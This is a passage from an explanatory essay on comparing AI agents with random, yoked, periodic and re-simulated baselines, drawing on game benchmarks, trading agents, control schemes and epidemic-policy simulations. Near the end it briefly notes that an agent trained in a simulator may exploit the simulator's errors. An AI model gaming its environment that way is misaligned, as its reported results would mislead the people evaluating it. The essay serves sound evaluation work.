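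The agent gained 9 coins by collecting better and 10 by lasting longer. Those 10 may still reflect skill, since the agent may have lasted longer by dodging well. A motionless baseline helps to check this. A yoked baseline copies the agent's episode length, which removes the credit for any skill that produced that length, as copying a trader's holding times would. A yoked result should therefore be reported with an ordinary one.

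The difficulty is that random players usually fail before step 150. The evaluator has a few ways to keep one going, and each changes the comparison:

- Switching off failure lets the random player collect points in places where the agent would have died.
- Restarting the game after each failure gives it several openings instead of one long game.
- Keeping only the random runs that reach step 150 on their own selects the luckiest 5% or so, which probably met fewer dangers.

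The yoked player also stops at an arbitrary moment, while the agent's episode usually ends in a failure. If a failure subtracts 100 points, the agent loses them each time it fails, but the yoked player never does. The evaluator should leave this penalty out of the comparison and report failures separately.

### When a short episode means success

All these corrections assume that lasting longer is good or at least neutral. In a maze, the best agent finishes in the fewest steps, so step count alone can't distinguish an agent that reached the exit quickly from one that died quickly.

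In one task from V-ICAL Bench, a character has to walk along the top of a cliff until it is directly above the goal, and then step down. Gemini 3.6 Flash stepped down on its eighth move and landed safely. Qwen2.5-VL-72B started from the same position but stepped down on its seventh move and fell, so two episodes of almost the same length had opposite outcomes.

Fan and colleagues record whether the agent passed separately from how much progress it made, and distinguish deaths from timeouts. The four best models played 1,368 episodes and failed 624. In 506 of the failures the agent died or otherwise lost within the game, and in 118 it ran out of steps. In shooting games, 98% of failures came before the step limit, compared with 73% in mazes. Surviving longer may greatly improve a model's results in a shooting game, but finding a better route matters more than having extra time when a model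 is lost in a maze.

Episodes can also end for reasons outside the game. In 247 of its 342 runs, Qwen3-VL-235B reached the limit on how much text and how many images it could take in. Fan and colleagues kept these runs in the average with whatever progress the model had made. The model scored 12.3 out of 100, below a random player's 14.0, but that score partly reflects the input limit rather than poor play. Dropping the interrupted runs would not give a fair score either, because long episodes are the most likely to hit the limit and the remaining 95 runs would contain too many quick wins and quick deaths.

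The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 deals with both early success and repeated attempts. For each completed level, an agent earns

min((human actions / agent actions)², 1.15)

An unfinished level scores zero, so giving up early never helps. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human reference scores 0.25 for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01, so blind search that eventually finds the solution scores very low. This scoring also penalises the careful experiments an agent needs to learn the rules.

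Action counts can still mislead if a comparison covers only the games that both systems finish. Of the 25 games, OPINE-World and its strongest rival, baseline1, both finished 13. OPINE-World used fewer actions in six of these and baseline1 in seven, with similar totals, so the two look equally good on them. But of the other 12 games, OPINE-World finished seven and baseline1 only one.

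## What changes when actions alter the environment?

A random player that copies a game agent's episode length has to actually play the game, because the agent's log doesn't record what other moves would have led to. Most of the random copies of trading agents didn't need a new run, on the assumption that the agent's own trades did not move prices.

### How far a trade moves the price

That assumption is safe for a small trader in a busy market. *The "double" square-root law* (2025), a study of the Tokyo Stock Exchange, gives a widely confirmed formula for how far an order pushes the price:

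price move = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Here Y is a constant. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) puts it at about 0.7 for Apple shares, or about half that after a correction.

Suppose a stock trades $10 billion a day and has a daily volatility of 1.5%. With Y at 0.7, a $10,000 order moves the price by about a tenth of a basis point, so the recorded prices stay almost exactly right after shifting the order to another day. A $100 million order moves the price by about 10 basis points, which is as large as many trading costs.

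The same $10,000 order could matter in a small market. If a token trades $1 million a day with a volatility of 20%, and the formula holds there too, the order moves the price by 1.4%. In a live test, the price record then includes the move the agent caused. A copy that buys a day earlier profits from some of that 1.4%, even though the price rose only because the agent bought. Many small agents can also move a price together, as the 3,505 agents that traded the same 12 memecoins may have done.

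### Actions that don't survive a move

In games, office software and simulations, nearly every action changes what comes next, so an action moved to another time may be impossible. Suppose an agent finds a key, uses it to open a door and takes the coin behind the door. Only one of the six orders of these actions works, and with a chain of five such actions only one order in 120 does. An agent that completes the longer chain therefore beats more than 99% of the shuffled copies of its log, even if it found the order by trial and error.

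Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, show that an environment can impose an order on an agent's actions even when the agent has no plan. In their simulated computer network, some actions become available only after others. Their random agent picks with equal probability among the valid actions at each step, yet it mostly explores in the early steps and takes other types of action later. Exploring first and taking other actions later is therefore not enough to show that an agent is planning.

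A moved action may also be possible but lead to a situation the agent never faced. Suppose an epidemic starts at 100 infections a week, and weekly infections grow by 50% without protective measures and shrink by 20% with them. Over eight weeks, the authorities can impose measures in only four.

| Weeks with measures | Total infections over eight weeks | Infections in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 735 | 207 |
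| 5 to 8 | 2,414 | 207 |

Both schedules include the same amount of intervention, but the later one leads to more than three times as many infections. An evaluator can't learn this from a log of the early schedule, because it has no data on an epidemic that grew unchecked for a month. An evaluator who moved the measures to later dates in the log but kept the recorded infections would wrongly give both schedules the same score.

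### Running the baseline afresh

The remedy is to run the baseline in the environment instead of rearranging the log. The evaluator records how often or how strongly the agent acted, then resets the simulator to the agent's starting state and random seed. A blind policy then acts the same amount at random moments, choosing only among actions that are valid at that moment. The evaluator repeats this many times, with the actions at different moments in each run, and ranks the agent's result among the baseline results.

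The blind policy may still fall short of its quota because it fails early or has no valid action at the chosen moment, so the evaluator should recount its actions after each run.

Two runs with the same random seed can still have different luck, as *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains for epidemic simulations. A seed fixes a list of random numbers, and most programs take the next number on the list whenever they need one. If an action changes how many numbers the program uses, every later event gets a different number.

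For example, suppose the list begins 0.30, 0.80, 0.10, and a person catches a disease if their number is below 0.50. Person 1 draws 0.30 and falls ill. The program uses 0.80 to decide how long the illness takes to appear, and person 2 draws 0.10 and also falls ill. Suppose a vaccine then lowers person 1's threshold to 0.20. Person 1 stays healthy, so the program skips the step that used 0.80. Person 2 draws that number instead and also stays healthy. Vaccinating person 1 seems to have protected person 2, although they never met.

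Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that other events cannot change it. The evaluator has to decide what counts as the same event. If a patient's appointment goes to a different nurse in the second run, the random number could be tied to the appointment or to the pairing of patient and nurse, and the evaluator would be answering a different question in each case.

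Averages over many independent seeds are valid without this fix, but aligned luck makes a comparison more precise. With M pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference between agent and baseline is

(Var(agent) + Var(baseline) − 2 × Cov(agent, baseline)) / M

If both scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of 0.9 within each pair, an evaluator needs a tenth as many pairs as with unrelated runs for the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports large reductions of this kind in some epidemic simulations.

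### Clocks as baselines

Random placement can be too easy to beat when the effect of each action wears off. Control engineers often use a baseline that acts by the clock instead. They call a scheme "consistent" if it acts in response to a signal and does at least as well as any fixed timetable with the same average rate of action.

Suppose a machine's setting drifts at random and a controller can reset it to zero. In suitable units, the expected squared error t hours after a reset is t, so a controller that resets every T hours has an average squared error of T/2. One that resets whenever the drift reaches Δ in either direction acts every Δ² hours on average and has an average squared error of Δ²/6. If the two act equally often, T = Δ², and the controller that responds to the drift has a third of the average squared error of the one that resets on a schedule.

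*Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system* (Meister, Aurzada and colleagues, 2023) proves that this advantage can disappear. In the system it studies, agents drift separately but should stay close together, and all of them reset as soon as any one has drifted too far. Above a certain number of agents, resetting on a clock at the same average rate works better. In a large group, the agent that triggers a reset is usually not the one whose error is being counted, so the timing is almost arbitrary for the other agents.

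Irregular resets produce more error than regular ones. Gaps of 1 and 3 hours between resets give an average squared error of (1²/2 + 3²/2) / 4 = 1.25, against 1 for two gaps of 2 hours. A controller that is equally likely to reset at any moment has twice the average squared error of one that resets at regular intervals with the same average rate. An agent could therefore beat a random baseline just by spacing its actions evenly, so evaluators should also run a periodic baseline.

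Chadha (2026) also found, in *A Score Is Not a Policy*, that fixed schedules beat a learned one. The study uses a small model that solves puzzles in eight passes. One part sets a direction for the part that works on the puzzle, and a learned trigger determines when to replace that direction. Chadha trained the model three times, froze the resulting models, and adjusted the trigger to set about two directions per puzzle. The same frozen models then solved the same puzzles with exactly two directions, set at fixed points.

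| Training run | Accuracy with learned timing | Accuracy with best fixed schedule | Directions set per puzzle by the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.70% | 48.75% | 2.00 |
| 2 | 48.61% | 48.95% | 1.97 |
| 3 | 47.49% | 47.55% | 1.91 |

Chadha reports the best of several fixed schedules, which slightly favours them in the comparison, so the small gaps in runs 2 and 3 may be luck. The larger gap in run 1 arose because the trigger replaced the direction at the earliest opportunity in 99% of puzzles, when waiting a few passes would have worked better.

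Run 3 also shows that two methods with nearly equal averages can behave differently. The trigger never changed the original direction in 79% of the puzzles. To average 1.91 directions per puzzle overall, it must have averaged more than five in the rest, while the fixed schedule set two in every puzzle.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares scheduled and triggered interventions in simulated conversations where language models gradually drift out of character. Triggered interventions were at least as frequent as scheduled ones but did not keep the characters more stable overall. The paper recommends matching the number of interventions in future comparisons.

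### When the environment learns

A fresh run from the same starting state is not enough if the environment contains other learning agents, because they may adapt differently to the agent being tested and to its baseline. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt*, using a simulated market where ten learning dealers quote prices to customers. Customers pay a half-spread, the distance between a dealer's quote and the market's reference price. Dealers can settle on wide half-spreads, and the trading venue tries to narrow them by sending more orders to the dealers with the tightest quotes.

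A wide quote may be a fair charge for risk, so the venue's rule is meant to intervene when risk is low. It scores each moment from recent price movements, then sets the strength of the intervention and announces it before the dealers quote. Without an intervention, every dealer gets an equal share of the orders, and at full strength, half of the orders are allocated according to the quotes. The rule intervenes in about one decision in five.

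Wu and colleagues compared this rule with three schedules that used exactly the same set of strengths at other times: one placed them at random, one shifted the whole sequence in time and wrapped the end around to the start, and one spaced them periodically. The exact match was possible because the dealers in this market cannot affect the price movements that the score is based on. A rule that reacted to the dealers' quotes would have produced different strengths in each run.

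The researchers trained 20 separate populations of dealers without interventions and saved a copy, or checkpoint, of each. From that checkpoint, the dealers adapted to each schedule separately, with the same amount of further training. For each population, the researchers then tested every schedule on the same ten market paths. Freezing the dealers would have shown how orders moved between them, but not how their quotes changed in response. Costs in the table are average half-spreads in ticks, the smallest possible price steps.

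| Placement of the same strengths | Cost in low-risk states | Cost in all states | Share of interventions in high-risk states |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the state of the market | 6.307 | 6.351 | 9.4% |
| At random | 6.347 | 6.342 | 19.4% |
| Circular shift | 6.346 | 6.341 | 21.5% |
| Periodic | 6.367 | 6.347 | 21.6% |

Timing the interventions by state rather than at random lowered the cost in low-risk states by 0.040 ticks, and did so in all 20 populations. Costs typically differed between populations by about twice that much, so the effect would have been hard to see if each schedule had started from different dealers.

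In high-risk states the cost rose by 0.131 ticks, again in every population, because the rule intervened there about half as often as random timing did. The average cost over all states rose by 0.009 ticks. The rule therefore moved costs from low-risk trades to high-risk ones, and a venue should prefer it to random timing only if it weighs low-risk costs more than 1.38 times as heavily as high-risk costs. However, the overall cost fell in versions of the market with 20 dealers or where some orders already followed the tightest quotes, and the gain in low-risk states reversed when the venue intervened very rarely.

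Matching the interventions' announced strengths did not ensure that they redirected the same number of orders. If all the dealers quote the same price, even a strong intervention moves no orders. The measure of how far orders departed from an equal split was 0.0622 when the rule placed interventions by state and 0.0629 when their timing was random. The rule redirected slightly fewer orders, so its advantage did not come from redirecting more. The redirected amount, like a trader's holding time, is partly an outcome, so it is better to match the announced amount and report the realised one.

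Wu and colleagues could compare the rule with no intervention only in a version where the dealers relearned their whole strategy. In that version, intervening at all produced most of the fall in low-risk costs, and placing the interventions well reduced them further by a smaller amount.

### Equal intensity in a simulated epidemic

In *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026), a language model kept a clear lead over a fixed rule after the two were approximately matched on the intensity of their measures. The system chooses epidemic measures for US states on a scale from 0 (no measures) to 1 (full lockdown). To find out what the language model contributed, Memon, Su and colleagues replaced it with a rule that set the measures in proportion to how severe the outbreak looked. The rule used the same estimates of spread and severity and obeyed the same public-health limits. The table gives cumulative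 hospitalisations in a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, compared with the simulation's reference historical policy.

| Who chose the measures | Average intensity | Change in hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.485 | −21.4% |
| Language model | about 0.50 | −36.5% |
| Language model with lessons from earlier simulations | about 0.50 | −39.3% |

A difference of about 0.015 in average intensity is unlikely to explain the language model's extra 15 points. Memon and colleagues attribute them to when and where the model used the measures. They infer this by elimination, though, because two policies with equal averages can still differ in everything else. In the eight-week example above, two schedules with the same average led to very different totals.

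The rule also differs from a random baseline because it responds to the outbreak. A rule that waits for signs of severity may act late, so it could do better or worse than random placement. To test the language model's timing, an evaluator could shuffle its intensity levels among the weeks within each state and rerun the simulation. Shuffling the levels among states within each week would test whether the model chose the right places. Both tests keep the average intensity exactly the same.

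Re-simulated baselines also depend on the simulator. An agent trained in a simulator may exploit its errors, and a blind baseline run in the same simulator would not expose this. Memon and colleagues therefore tested six ways of choosing measures, including three versions of their own system, in both their learned simulator and the separate epidemic model that had generated its training data. The six ranked the same in both, and the reduction in hospitalisations for each differed by at most 16% between the two. But the simulator learned the effects of measures from the epidemic model, so the two could agree even if the epidemic model had those effects wrong.
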